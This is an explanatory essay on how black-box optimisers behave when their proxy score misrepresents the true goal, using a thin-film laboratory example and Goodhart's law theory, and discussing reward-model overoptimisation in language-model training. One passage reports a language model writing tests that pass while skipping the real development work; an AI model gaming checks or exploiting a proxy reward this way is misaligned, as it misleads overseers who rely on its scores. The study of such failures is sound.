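# How black-box optimisers behave under a misspecified proxy objective when measurements and intermediate values are perturbed

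## What is a black-box optimiser chasing, and where can its score go wrong?

Black-box optimisation is the search for a good design when the only way to learn about a design is to try it and read its score. The optimiser has no formula for the score and no gradient, the slope that would show which way to move. Scientists and engineers use such methods to tune databases, place components on chips, design molecules and mix materials, and they can usually afford few trials, because each one costs time or money. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, write the task as finding

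$$x^* \in \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} f(x),$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of allowed designs and $f(x)$ is the score of design $x$. In each round the optimiser proposes a design, receives a number, adds the pair to its history and proposes again, until the budget of evaluations runs out. "Black box" means, for Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, that the scores of the designs tried are the only accessible information about $f$.

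This definition doesn't require $f$ to measure what anybody wants. In practice, $f$ is often a proxy that is quick to measure and tends to correlate with something slow or costly to measure, or vaguely defined. Even a perfect optimiser then returns the design with the best proxy value, which may not be the best design.

### A film, two quality values and one score

A robot laboratory called Ada gives a concrete case. MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues (2019), in *Self-driving laboratory for accelerated discovery of thin-film materials*, built it to make and test films of spiro-OMeTAD, an organic semiconductor that carries positive charges ("holes") out of a type of solar cell. The optimiser chose two things: how much of a cobalt dopant (an additive that creates charge carriers) to mix in, from none up to one dopant molecule per molecule of spiro-OMeTAD, and how long to heat the film. The robot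 then coated a glass slide, heated it, recorded light spectra and pressed an electrical probe onto the film. Software turned the spectra into an absorbance, which tracks how many molecules carry a charge, and the electrical readings into a conductance. The score was the ratio of the two, which MacLeod and colleagues named "pseudomobility":

$$P = \frac{\text{conductance}}{\text{absorbance}}.$$

They wanted high hole mobility, which is how readily the charges move. Measuring it validly usually requires a complete multilayer device, which is far too slow for a robot that processes a film about every 20 minutes.

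A user of the same machine might instead want solar cells that last. Lifetime is even slower to measure. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Determinants of Stability in Spiro‐OMeTAD‐Based Hole‐Transporting Layers* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists durability results for cells with this material at times from about 350 to about 5,000 hours. In 350 hours Ada could make and score about a thousand films, so the user will want a fast substitute for lifetime. *Artificial Intelligence for Instability in Inorganic Perovskites* (2026) recommends a similar approach for solar-cell materials, with a measure such as median lifetime as the target and early diagnostic signals as quick indicators, calibrated against a smaller set of real lifetime tests. An uncalibrated pseudomobility score would be a cruder version of this. The resulting scoring chain is as follows.

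| Step | Symbol | In the film example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | $x$ | dopant ratio, heating time |
| Raw measurements | $m$ | light spectra, currents, voltages |
| Intermediate values | $z$ | conductance, absorbance |
| Proxy objective | $P$ | conductance divided by absorbance |
| True objective | $V$ | lifetime of the solar cell in use |

The optimiser receives $P$ but never $V$, which lies outside the chain. $V$ depends on the design through the chemistry of the film, and it may be impossible to calculate from $m$ or $z$.

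### Misspecification, noise and regret

Suppose there are only three films. Film A scores 9 and lasts 600 hours, film B scores 7 and lasts 1,100 hours, and film C scores 4 and lasts 900 hours. The scores don't have to match the lifetimes, since an optimiser only has to put the designs in the right order, but they rank A above B, which lasts longer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines misspecification as a proxy's failure to preserve the true objective's order of preference. It matters just as much here that the mismatch is systematic, so it remains however often someone measures the films.

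The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, makes a similar distinction. It defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably over repeated measurements, and random error as the part that varies unpredictably. People generally assume that random error averages to zero. Misspecification resembles systematic error, but the instrument may be flawless. A hundred measurements of film A give a very precise pseudomobility but no information about the film's lifetime.

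Noise is the random part of the error, and the kind that matters most here is multiplicative. A random factor $\varepsilon$, usually with mean one, multiplies a value, so the optimiser's chain works with $\varepsilon m$ or $\varepsilon z$ in place of $m$ or $z$. If the factor typically varies by 10 per cent, a reading of 100 is off by about 10 and a reading of 10 by about 1. *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation* (2026) lists a close relative, "fitness-proportional" noise, whose strength grows with the score. Averaging helps if each evaluation draws a new factor, but not if one factor stays fixed for the whole run. Ada measured each film at seven spots and reported the mean, which reduces the typical error by a factor of $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6, if the errors at the spots are independent.

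Noise in the chain also differs from disturbances in making a film, such as an uneven coating. In the simulations in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025), a disturbance in one process step carries over into later steps and changes the sample, while measurement noise changes only the data the optimiser receives. Likewise, multiplying conductance readings by random factors doesn't change the film or its lifetime.

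Research on noisy optimisation usually seeks the optimum of what *Confidence-based Ranking* calls the "true" function. Here "true" means only that the score is free of noise. For the three films, that optimum is A, so a method can find it exactly and still give the user the shortest-lived film.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly the search selects for high values of $P$. The simplest measure is the number of designs compared, since the best of 1,000 films is selected from far more candidates than the best of 10. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) instead uses a threshold, keeping only the states whose metric reaches some value $c$, so that a higher $c$ means more pressure. Taking the best of $N$ designs is roughly the same as setting $c$ so that one design in $N$ reaches it.

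To judge the outcome, an experimenter who knows $V$ can compute the true regret,

$$\max_{x} V(x) - V(\hat{x}),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the design that the optimiser recommends. It is a version of what *Adjusted Expected Improvement for Cumulative Regret Minimization in Noisy Bayesian Optimization* (2022) calls simple regret, which concerns the final solution and not performance over the whole run, but with $V$ in place of the score. Recommending film A costs 500 hours of true regret and no regret at all on the score. Suppose now that an unlucky draw makes A read 6.5. The optimiser recommends B, and true regret drops to zero. Under a wrong proxy a bad reading can do the user a favour, which is one reason to be careful with the inference from "performs well under noise" to "copes with a wrong objective".

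### How four kinds of optimiser search

Random search draws designs from a fixed distribution, for instance dopant ratios and heating times spread evenly over their ranges, and keeps the one with the best score. Earlier results don't influence later draws, so the optimisation pressure depends on how many designs the user draws.

Evolution strategies work in generations. In each one, CMA-ES, the variant that Hansen describes, samples a population of designs from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them by score and moves the centre of the distribution to a weighted average of the best ones. It also adapts the width and shape of the distribution. The update uses the ranking of the designs, not the size of their scores.

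Ada used a form of Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the scores so far. The surrogate gives an expected score and an uncertainty for every untried design. An acquisition function uses these to estimate how useful each trial would be, and the optimiser next tries the design with the highest estimate. At the end, it returns either the tried design with the best score or the design with the highest expected score under the surrogate (Frazier, 2018, *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*).

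A language-model proposer receives a task description and the earlier designs with their scores, and returns the next design as text. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) reports that such proposers often follow a greedy, line-like path and either converge quickly or commit to a poor direction. In newer agentic set-ups, the model can also write code, analyse past trials and call a conventional optimiser before each trial.

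The task description stretches the definition of a black box, because it gives the agent information that the scores do not contain. When Chen and colleagues hid the names of the task and its variables on six real-world tasks, the agent's mean benchmark result was 0.465, and it rose to 0.595 when they restored the names. Their agents beat the best conventional optimisers in four of five domains. In the fifth, database tuning, the Bayesian method TuRBO won with 0.660 against 0.525. These results measure how high and how fast each method climbs on $f$, with noise-free scores and with $f$ taken as the goal, so they do not rank the methods for a user whose $V$ differs from $f$. A method that climbs better may even be worse for that user, because it applies more optimisation pressure to $f$ within the same budget.

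### Four ways for score and goal to part

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant identify four mechanisms behind the failures now called Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

An imperfect proxy is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. With lifetime $V$ and score $P$ on a common scale, we can model the score as $P = V + \text{error}$, where the error is independent of $V$. The film with the highest score then probably has both a long lifetime and an error that raises its score. If lifetimes and errors are both normally distributed with the same spread, a film that scores 3 units above average has an expected lifetime only 1.5 units above average. In the film example, the error comes from instrument jitter and from everything that affects lifetime but doesn't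 show up in the pseudomobility. Repeated measurement removes only the jitter.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, identify this mechanism with the "optimizer's curse" and point out that a Bayesian estimate, which pulls high scores back towards typical values, removes the predictable disappointment. This correction may not lead to a better film, because when every film has the same spread of error, it lowers the forecasts without changing the ranking. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, harder selection still raises the expected value of the goal, but by less than the increase in the score. According to work reviewed in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), whether this gain persists under strong selection pressure depends on how thick the tails of the goal and of the discrepancy are.

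Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Ada's formula has such a boundary. MacLeod and colleagues note that their expression for the number of charge carriers is valid only up to one dopant molecule per molecule of spiro-OMeTAD, because beyond that point doubly charged molecules appear in more than minimal amounts. They capped the search at this ratio. The cap was sensible because one of their two runs first clustered around a local peak at roughly the maximum doping, before it found a better region at a ratio of about 0.4. With a wider range, that early cluster could have moved into a region where a higher proxy score no longer means higher mobility. Manheim and Garrabrant give the parallel case of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits.

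Causal Goodhart occurs when an optimiser raises the score by a route that bypasses the goal. If, among films made in the ordinary way, the conductive ones are also the cleanly formed ones, and clean films last longer, then conductance is a fair sign of a long life. But an optimiser that can also vary the usual lithium salt can raise conductance through doping. Shin and colleagues report that standard doping lifts the conductivity of spiro-OMeTAD from about $10^{-8}$ to between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$ siemens per centimetre. The lithium salt also attracts moisture, its ions migrate through the device under light and heat, and the additive that keeps it dissolved lowers the film's softening temperature from 125 °C to below 70 °C. Doping therefore raises conductance but shortens lifetime. Dividing by absorbance cancels the part of the gain that comes only from extra carriers, but mobility also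 varies with doping, so the score can still favour a doped film. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a software example in which a language model writes tests that pass but skips the development work that made passing tests a sign of correct code.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims. The laboratory reads absorbance in a narrow band of wavelengths around 500 nanometres. A supplier whose pay depends on pseudomobility could add an ingredient that lowers absorbance in just that band, which would shrink the denominator and inflate the score. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the (possibly apocryphal) story of colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras. The other agent could also come from the search space itself. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain some elements that implement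 adversarial strategies. A space of computer programs might be rich enough, but a recipe with two settings is too simple.

Demski and Garrabrant also suggest a rough order in which the mechanisms appear as optimisation grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. If they are right, a test under weak optimisation will mostly involve the regressional mechanism, and a good result will be weak evidence about the other three.

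### What random noise can imitate

Random noise can imitate regressional Goodhart directly, because the simple model of that mechanism is a goal plus a random error. Multiplicative noise fits the model after a change of scale. If a factor $\varepsilon$ multiplies the conductance, it multiplies the pseudomobility too, and

$$\log \tilde{P} = \log P + \log \varepsilon,$$

where $\tilde{P}$ is the noisy score. The optimiser will tend to pick films with lucky factors, just as it would pick films with flattering errors. However, the quantity that plays the part of the goal in this equation is $P$, the noiseless proxy. The noise opens a new gap between $\tilde{P}$ and $P$, and the old gap between $P$ and lifetime stays where it was.

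The other mechanisms need an error with some structure. The extremal mechanism needs an error that depends on the design, so that the score is reliably too favourable in one region, but an independent random factor favours no region. The causal mechanism needs a setting, such as the lithium salt, that moves the score without moving the goal in the same way. The adversarial mechanism needs an adversary that responds to the scoring rule, which a random number generator does not do. Keeping one random factor for a whole run makes the error permanent and so closer to misspecification, but a permanent random error still does not grow as the search optimises harder.

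Suppose someone multiplies Ada's readings by random factors with a spread of 20 per cent, and the optimiser still settles on a dopant ratio of about 0.4. It has found the peak of the pseudomobility despite the noise. That suits a user who wants mobility, but for a user who wants a cell that lasts, the peak was in the wrong place even without noise. If an optimiser still finds good designs under injected noise, what does that show about its behaviour under a wrong proxy?

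## When does choosing the highest score stop serving the true objective?

The simple model behind regressional Goodhart is a true value plus an error,

$$P = V + \xi,$$

with $\xi$ independent of $V$. In the earlier film example, where both were normal with the same spread, half of the excess score was real. Other errors give other shares. The real part can hold steady, shrink or vanish as selection gets harder, and this depends mostly on the error's tail, i.e. on how quickly the probability of ever larger errors dies away.

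We can see which happens by raising the selection threshold $c$ and tracking the mean true value of the designs whose proxy score is at least $c$, $\mathbb{E}[V \mid P \ge c]$.

### Light tails and heavy tails

If one design is worth 1 and another is worth 0, the first needs an error of at least $c-1$ to reach the threshold $c$, and the second needs an error of at least $c$. With standard normal errors, the better design is about 17 times as likely to reach the threshold at $c=3$ and about 110 times as likely at $c=5$. Large normal errors become rare so quickly that the same small difference in true value matters more as the threshold rises. If the probability of an error above $x$ is instead $1/x^2$, a power law with tail index 2, the better design is 23 per cent more likely to reach the threshold at $c=10$ and only 2 per cent more likely at $c=100$.

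Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. For light tails, their condition is

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\frac{\Pr(\xi>c+1)}{\Pr(\xi>c)}=0.$$

If it holds, and $V$ has a finite mean and no upper limit, then the mean true value of the survivors grows without bound. The heavy-tailed result needs three things. $V$ must have a finite mean. The error must be subexponential, which roughly means that when the sum of two independent errors is huge, one of them is almost always responsible. And the tail of $V$ must be lighter than the error's by a sufficient margin: for some $p>1$,

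$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\frac{c^{p}\,\Pr(V>c)}{\Pr(\xi>c)}=0.$$

Then $\mathbb{E}[V\mid P\ge c]$ tends to $\mathbb{E}[V]$ as $c$ increases, so the highest-scoring designs are no better on average than designs picked at random. Power-law and lognormal errors are both subexponential.

Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The name is a little strong, since the user ends up back at the average and not below it. If the error is independent, a better design is at least as likely to reach the threshold as a worse one, so the designs that reach it can't be worse on average than the whole pool.

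Designs that pass a high threshold can still have a lower average $V$ than those that pass a lower one. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show how this average changes as the threshold rises, for $V$ spread uniformly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, which are on the boundary between light-tailed and heavy-tailed, a better design's relative advantage in the chance of passing is the same at every high threshold. The mean of $V$ rises and then levels off, at 0.90 if the errors average 0.1 and at 0.58 if they average 1. With power-law errors, it rises and then falls back to 0.5, the mean without selection. As the threshold rises, $V$ and $P$ can become negatively correlated among the designs that pass. This is because a power-law error that has to exceed some large amount overshoots it, on average, in proportion to that amount.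 Poor designs need larger errors to pass, so they overshoot further and tend to get the highest scores.

When an optimiser compares $n$ designs, its choice can depend on the largest of the $n$ errors. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this largest error grows like $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$ for tails of the form $\exp(-x^\theta)$ with $\theta<1$. Among 1,000 draws, the largest averages about 3.2 for standard normal errors, 7.5 for exponential errors with mean one, and 58 for the squares of those exponential errors ($\theta = 1/2$). If the true values are standard normal, the best of 1,000 designs has a true value of about 3.2, so an error of 58 would largely determine which design scores highest.

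*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* classifies the possible outcomes by how the correlation between $V$ and $P$ and the mean of $V$ behave among designs with $P>c$ as $c$ rises.

| Case | Correlation of $V$ and $P$ | Mean of $V$ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays above zero | tends to the maximum of $V$ | power-law $V$, power-law error with a thinner tail |
| Benign | tends to zero | tends to the maximum of $V$ | normal $V$, independent normal error |
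| Weak | no condition | stays below some level short of the maximum | uniform $V$, exponential or power-law error |
| Strong | no condition | tends to the minimum of $V$ | exponential $V$, with large errors concentrated on low values |

Papers define "strong" and "weak" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law strong as soon as the correlation among top scorers turns negative, so they would classify uniform $V$ with power-law errors as strong, although it is weak by the table's definition.

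### Catastrophic Goodhart under a KL limit

Penalising KL divergence, a common safeguard, doesn't rule out the heavy-tailed failure. Developers usually apply this penalty when they train a language model against a reward model, which is a learned score for the language model's answers. The KL divergence between the trained model and the original is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. Developers hope that a model close to the original stays in the region where the score is accurate.

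Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's scores have a heavy tail and a finite mean, another model can achieve an arbitrarily high mean score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. It can do this by very rarely giving answers with extremely high scores. Suppose the probability of a score above $x$ is $1/x^2$ for $x \geq 1$. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand doubles the mean score from about 2 to about 4, with a divergence of only 0.006 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Choosing the higher-scoring of two random answers produces a divergence of 0.19 nats. If the true value has a light tail, such a small divergence can hardly change it, so nearly all of the gain in score is error.

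Kwa and colleagues point out that training won't necessarily find such policies, even though they exist. They also looked for heavy tails in actual reward models. For Starling 7B-alpha, a medium-sized reward model, the scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model were approximately normally distributed. They searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but using the best one in 1 per cent of answers would require a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raise the mean score by only about 0.02. They prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of $V$, the true value grows without limit as the penalty is relaxed. Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. They prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the mean score finite for tails of the form $\exp(-x^\theta)$, which don't include power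 laws.

### Errors that depend on the design

The assumption that error is independent of the true value is plausible for instrument jitter but hard to accept for misspecification. Pseudomobility and lifetime both depend on the film's recipe, so the gap between them does too. The lithium salt, for instance, produces a large positive error where the true value is low. Kwa and colleagues concede that real reward models seem to violate the independence assumption, and that the obvious ways of weakening it make their light-tailed theorem false.

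In their counterexample, the true value $V$ is standard normal, designs with $V$ between −1 and 1 have a normal error with variance 4, and all other designs have no error. Every error is light-tailed and averages zero at each value of $V$. But a mediocre design with a large positive error reaches a high threshold far more often than an excellent design does, so the mean true value of the selected designs stops growing as the threshold rises. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the noisy designs with $V$ near 1 are the most likely of the noisy designs to reach the threshold.) If the same error applied to every design, the mean would rise without limit, so measuring the best designs more accurately makes selection worse in this case.

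Dependence is harmless in one important case. If $V$ and $\xi$ are jointly normal, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives, for high thresholds,

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid P>c]\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Cov}(V,\xi)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(\xi)+2\operatorname{Cov}(V,\xi)}\;c .$$

The numerator is the covariance of $V$ and $P$. Selection therefore lowers the true value only if score and value were negatively related among ordinary designs, and nobody would choose such a proxy. When $V$ and $P$ are jointly normal, the relation that made the proxy attractive also holds at extreme scores.

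When the error depends on $V$, selecting for a high score can drive the mean of $V$ among survivors to its minimum. The same paper gives an example in which $V$ is exponentially distributed and the error follows a power law, with large errors tied to small values of $V$. As the selection threshold $c$ rises, the mean of $V$ among survivors tends to zero. If the error's density falls as $x^{-b}$, this mean falls as $c^{-(b-1)}$, so it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case.

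El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which raising the score threshold $c$ drives the mean of $V$ among the selected designs to minus infinity. In their case, $V$ is zero or negative, and worse designs are exponentially rarer. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of $V$, but its tail becomes slightly thicker as the design gets worse, so extreme scores come increasingly from terrible designs. The mean falls slowly. A rough calculation suggests that it falls as the square root of $\ln c$, so the threshold must be in the millions before the selected designs typically have a $V$ of −3.

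These distributions are artificial. *Constructing Goodhart*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies trade-offs as a more ordinary source of dependence. A factory scored on the number of nails it makes can raise its score harmlessly by buying better machines. Once the easy improvements are gone, it makes more nails by making them smaller. A commenter there suggests a two-variable version, in which the user wants to maximise $x+y$ subject to $x^2+y^2\le 2$ but can only measure $x$. The best point is $x=y=1$, where $x+y=2$, but maximising $x$ leads to $x=\sqrt2,\ y=0$, where $x+y\approx1.41$. Inside the circle, raising $x$ also raises $x+y$, which is why $x$ looked like a good proxy, and the harm begins only at the boundary. According to the post, the user should still maximise the proxy as hard as possible when the noise is unrelated and roughly constant in size.

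*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from theorems of this kind that the strong case is plausibly the default for heavily optimised AI systems, because the conditions for the milder cases are narrow. This goes beyond the theorems, which establish that unbounded harm is possible for certain joint distributions of $V$ and $\xi$ but do not establish how common those distributions are. The theorems still undermine any argument that infers safety from a high correlation between proxy and goal among ordinary designs.

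### Multiplying instead of adding

Injected noise that multiplies a value behaves differently from an additive error. Let

$$P=\varepsilon V,$$

where $V$ lies between 0 and 1 and the positive factor $\varepsilon$ is independent of the design. A design worth $v$ reaches the threshold if $\varepsilon \geq c/v$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ has a power-law tail, so that $\Pr(\varepsilon>x)=Cx^{-\alpha}$ for large $x$. Then

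$$\Pr(P\ge c\mid V=v)=C\left(\frac{v}{c}\right)^{\alpha}=v^{\alpha}\cdot Cc^{-\alpha}.$$

The threshold appears only in a factor common to all designs. For $\alpha=2$, a design worth 1 is therefore four times as likely to pass the threshold as a design worth 0.5, however high the threshold is. With an additive error of the same tail, this advantage disappears as the threshold rises.

The survivors therefore follow the original distribution of $V$ weighted by $v^\alpha$, and their mean tends to

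$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid P\ge c]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[V^{\alpha+1}]}{\mathbb{E}[V^{\alpha}]}.$$

For $V$ uniform on $[0,1]$ and $\alpha=2$, this is $\mathbb{E}[V^3]/\mathbb{E}[V^2]=(1/4)/(1/3)=0.75$, against 0.5 under the additive error. The weighting by $v^\alpha$ follows from Breiman's lemma, which *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (Ho and Dombry, 2017) states as $\Pr(\varepsilon V>c)\sim\mathbb{E}[V^\alpha]\Pr(\varepsilon>c)$, when it is applied only to designs with $V$ below a given level.

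A lognormal factor, one whose logarithm is normal, is milder still. Its tail is "rapidly varying", meaning that $\Pr(\varepsilon>c/v)$ becomes negligible next to $\Pr(\varepsilon>c)$ as $c$ grows, for every $v$ below 1. *Distribution and asymptotics under beta random scaling* (2008) notes this property for a class of unbounded distributions that includes the lognormal. If the log of the factor has standard deviation 0.5 and the threshold is two standard deviations up on the log scale, a design worth 1 is about 64 times as likely to pass as one worth 0.5. At four standard deviations, it is almost 900 times as likely. The survivors' mean tends to 1, the maximum of $V$. If we *added* a lognormal error to the same $V$, the mean would go back to 0.5.

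Taking logarithms explains the difference, because it turns the factor into an added error without changing the ranking. On the log scale, a lognormal factor becomes a normal error, which is light-tailed, and a power-law factor becomes an exponential error, which is the boundary case. Selection would become useless only if the factor had a tail heavier than any power law, but its mean would then be infinite instead of one. If the factor has a power-law tail and a finite mean, its index is at least 1, so the limit for uniform $V$ is at least $2/3$.

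Independent multiplicative noise is a mild test, because a method that naively takes the highest score will do well under it at high optimisation pressure, even if the method cannot recognise or resist a misleading score.

### What the noise costs with 1,000 designs

Asymptotic results can hide a considerable loss at realistic budgets. Let $\log V$ be standard normal, so that the median design is worth 1, and let the log-noise have standard deviation 0.5. Suppose an optimiser measures each of 1,000 designs once and picks the one with the highest score.

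The log score has variance $1+0.25=1.25$ and standard deviation 1.118. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the winner's log score averages $3.24\times1.118=3.62$. Of this, the share $1/1.25$, or 80 per cent, is real, which leaves an average log value of 2.90. Converting back from logs, the winner reports about 37 and is truly worth about 18. A noise-free choice from the same designs would be worth about 26. (These are exponentials of mean logs, so they describe typical outcomes and not averages. Rescaling the factor to have mean one would lower every score by 12 per cent and leave the choice unchanged.)

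The winning design's score is twice its true value. This is the optimizer's curse again. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls it the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item. The true regret is about 8, well below the overstatement of 19, and the chosen design is still worth 18 times a typical one.

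Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, derive the general formula. If goal and proxy are jointly normal and standardised with correlation $\rho$, the best of $N$ has expected true value

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{best}}]=\rho\,\mathbb{E}[\max(P_1,\dots,P_N)]\approx\rho\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

In the example, with logarithms in place of $V$ and $P$, $\rho$ is 0.894. Matching the result of $N$ trials with a perfect score takes about $N^{1/\rho^2}$ trials with a noisy one, or about 5,600 for $N=1{,}000$. This approximation is crude at practical budgets, and using the expected maxima directly gives about 4,000. Noise of this kind therefore increases the number of trials needed, but a user who can run them still gets the good design.

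### Noise with an unequal spread

The effect may not be mild if the noise factor's distribution differs between designs. Suppose there are 1,000 designs worth 1.0 whose log-noise has standard deviation 0.1, and 1,000 worth 0.5 whose log-noise has standard deviation 1.0. If the log-noise is normal with mean 0, its maximum over 1,000 designs is typically about 3.24 standard deviations. The best score will then be about $e^{0.1\times3.24}=1.4$ in the better group and $0.5\times e^{3.24}=12.8$ in the worse group, so the highest-scoring design almost certainly comes from the worse group.

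With fewer designs the outcome is quite different, as a direct calculation shows.

| Designs in each group | Chance that the winner comes from the worse group | Mean true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Blind choice | 50% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.50 |

Someone who tested the score on pairs of designs would find it useful, because it picks the better design three times in four. With ten designs on each side, however, choosing the highest score does worse than no selection. This is partly because the noise is centred on the log scale, which gives the wide factor a mean above one. Even if both factors have mean one, the bad group's best score among 1,000 is still about 7.8, and the result is the same.

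Repeated measurement with fresh noise would remove the problem, because the errors are not biased in the usual sense. With a single measurement, or a factor that stays fixed, the spread gives the worse designs a systematic advantage. The same mechanism operates in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's construction, where the designs with the widest errors get the extreme scores and the damage depends on whether those designs are bad. How harsh a noise test is therefore depends less on the amount of noise than on how its spread varies across designs.

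### Measured curves

If experimenters know $V$, they can plot it against optimisation pressure. The usual tool is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It is random search with the model as the source of designs. The KL divergence between its output and a single draw is

$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

so pressure grows only with the logarithm of $n$. One batch of answers is enough for a whole curve. As OpenAI, the company behind much of this work, explains, one can draw $N$ answers and average over every possible subset of size $n$. An answer ranked $k$-th from the bottom by the proxy wins in $\binom{k-1}{n-1}$ of the $\binom{N}{n}$ subsets, which gives its weight in the average.

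The curve can take different shapes when the proxy is imperfect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so more samples can only help. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four shapes: steady improvement, immediate decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. Best-of-$n$ can also produce two peaks if the average true value rises and falls twice as the proxy score increases.

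The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies and read off the gold score. It rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the best-of-$n$ curves with

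$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

which peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and is back at its starting point at $d=\alpha/\beta$. They chose this formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $n=60{,}000$. (That sixtyfold increase takes the divergence from about 6 nats to about 10, and $d$ from 2.4 to only 3.2.) Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, gave a similar rise and fall with $\beta\log d$ in place of $\beta d$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also reduced the damage.

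Gao and colleagues show that if the gold score and the error are normal and independent, the gold score must keep rising with the proxy score, so this kind of random error cannot explain the fall. They attribute the decline mainly to the extremal mechanism, because harder optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Heavy-tailed errors are another candidate, but Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they examined and think dependence between error and true value is the better explanation. If so, adding independent noise to the proxy would not have reproduced the decline.

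In a newer experiment by Reddy M and Karmakar, the true objective could be checked directly. Each task was to reproduce the behaviour of a hidden short program built from six arithmetic operations, and the true reward was the fraction of eight input–output examples that a candidate matched when run. The proxy was a simple regression, trained on 1,000 labelled programs per task, whose inputs were the candidate's length, its operations and its pairs of neighbouring operations. Over 60 tasks, a single random candidate had a true reward of 0.079. Selection by running the programs raised this steadily to 0.83 at $N=2{,}048$. With selection by the proxy, the true reward peaked near $N=512$ and fell to 0.10 at $N=2{,}048$, slightly above that of a random candidate, while the proxy score kept rising.

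Someone who saw only the proxy would have had no reason to stop at 512. Maier and colleagues argue that users can't predict where a higher proxy score will stop serving the true objective. Gao and colleagues could predict that point in their experiments from fitted curves, but fitting those curves required gold scores, which a user with only a proxy doesn't have.

The fall does not always occur. Reddy M and Karmakar repeated the experiment in a much richer space of about ten billion programs, and predicted in writing beforehand that the weak proxy would collapse there too. The true score of its picks reached 0.191 at $N=256$ and was 0.184 at $N=4{,}096$, a difference well within chance. A stronger proxy, built from decision trees over 359 features, was still improving at $N=4{,}096$, where its picks had a true score of 0.357. That was only 59 per cent of the score achieved by running the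 same number of candidate programs and selecting on the results, down from 94 per cent at the lowest selection pressure.

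## Why does it matter at which stage the noise enters?

In the calculations so far, the random factor multiplied the score. It can also multiply the raw measurements or the intermediate values, in which case it passes through every formula between that point and the score. Those formulas can shrink the noise, enlarge it or turn it into a consistent bias towards the wrong design.

### One factor at three stages

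Take a random factor $\varepsilon$ with mean one, independent of the design, and let it multiply the final score. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon P(x)]=P(x),$$

so the design with the best expected score stays the same. One unlucky reading can still put two designs in the wrong order, but enough repeats will correct it.

Suppose instead that $\varepsilon$ multiplies an intermediate value $z$, and that a formula $g$ computes the score from $z$. The optimiser then receives $g(\varepsilon z)$. A Taylor expansion gives its approximate mean:

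$$\mathbb{E}[g(\varepsilon z)]\approx g(z)+\tfrac12\,g''(z)\,z^2\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $\varepsilon$ and $g''$ is the second derivative of $g$, which measures its curvature. If $g$ bends downwards, an over-reading adds less to the score than an equally large under-reading takes away, so the noise lowers the expected score. If $g$ bends upwards, the noise raises it. A straight line has no curvature, and its expected score stays right.

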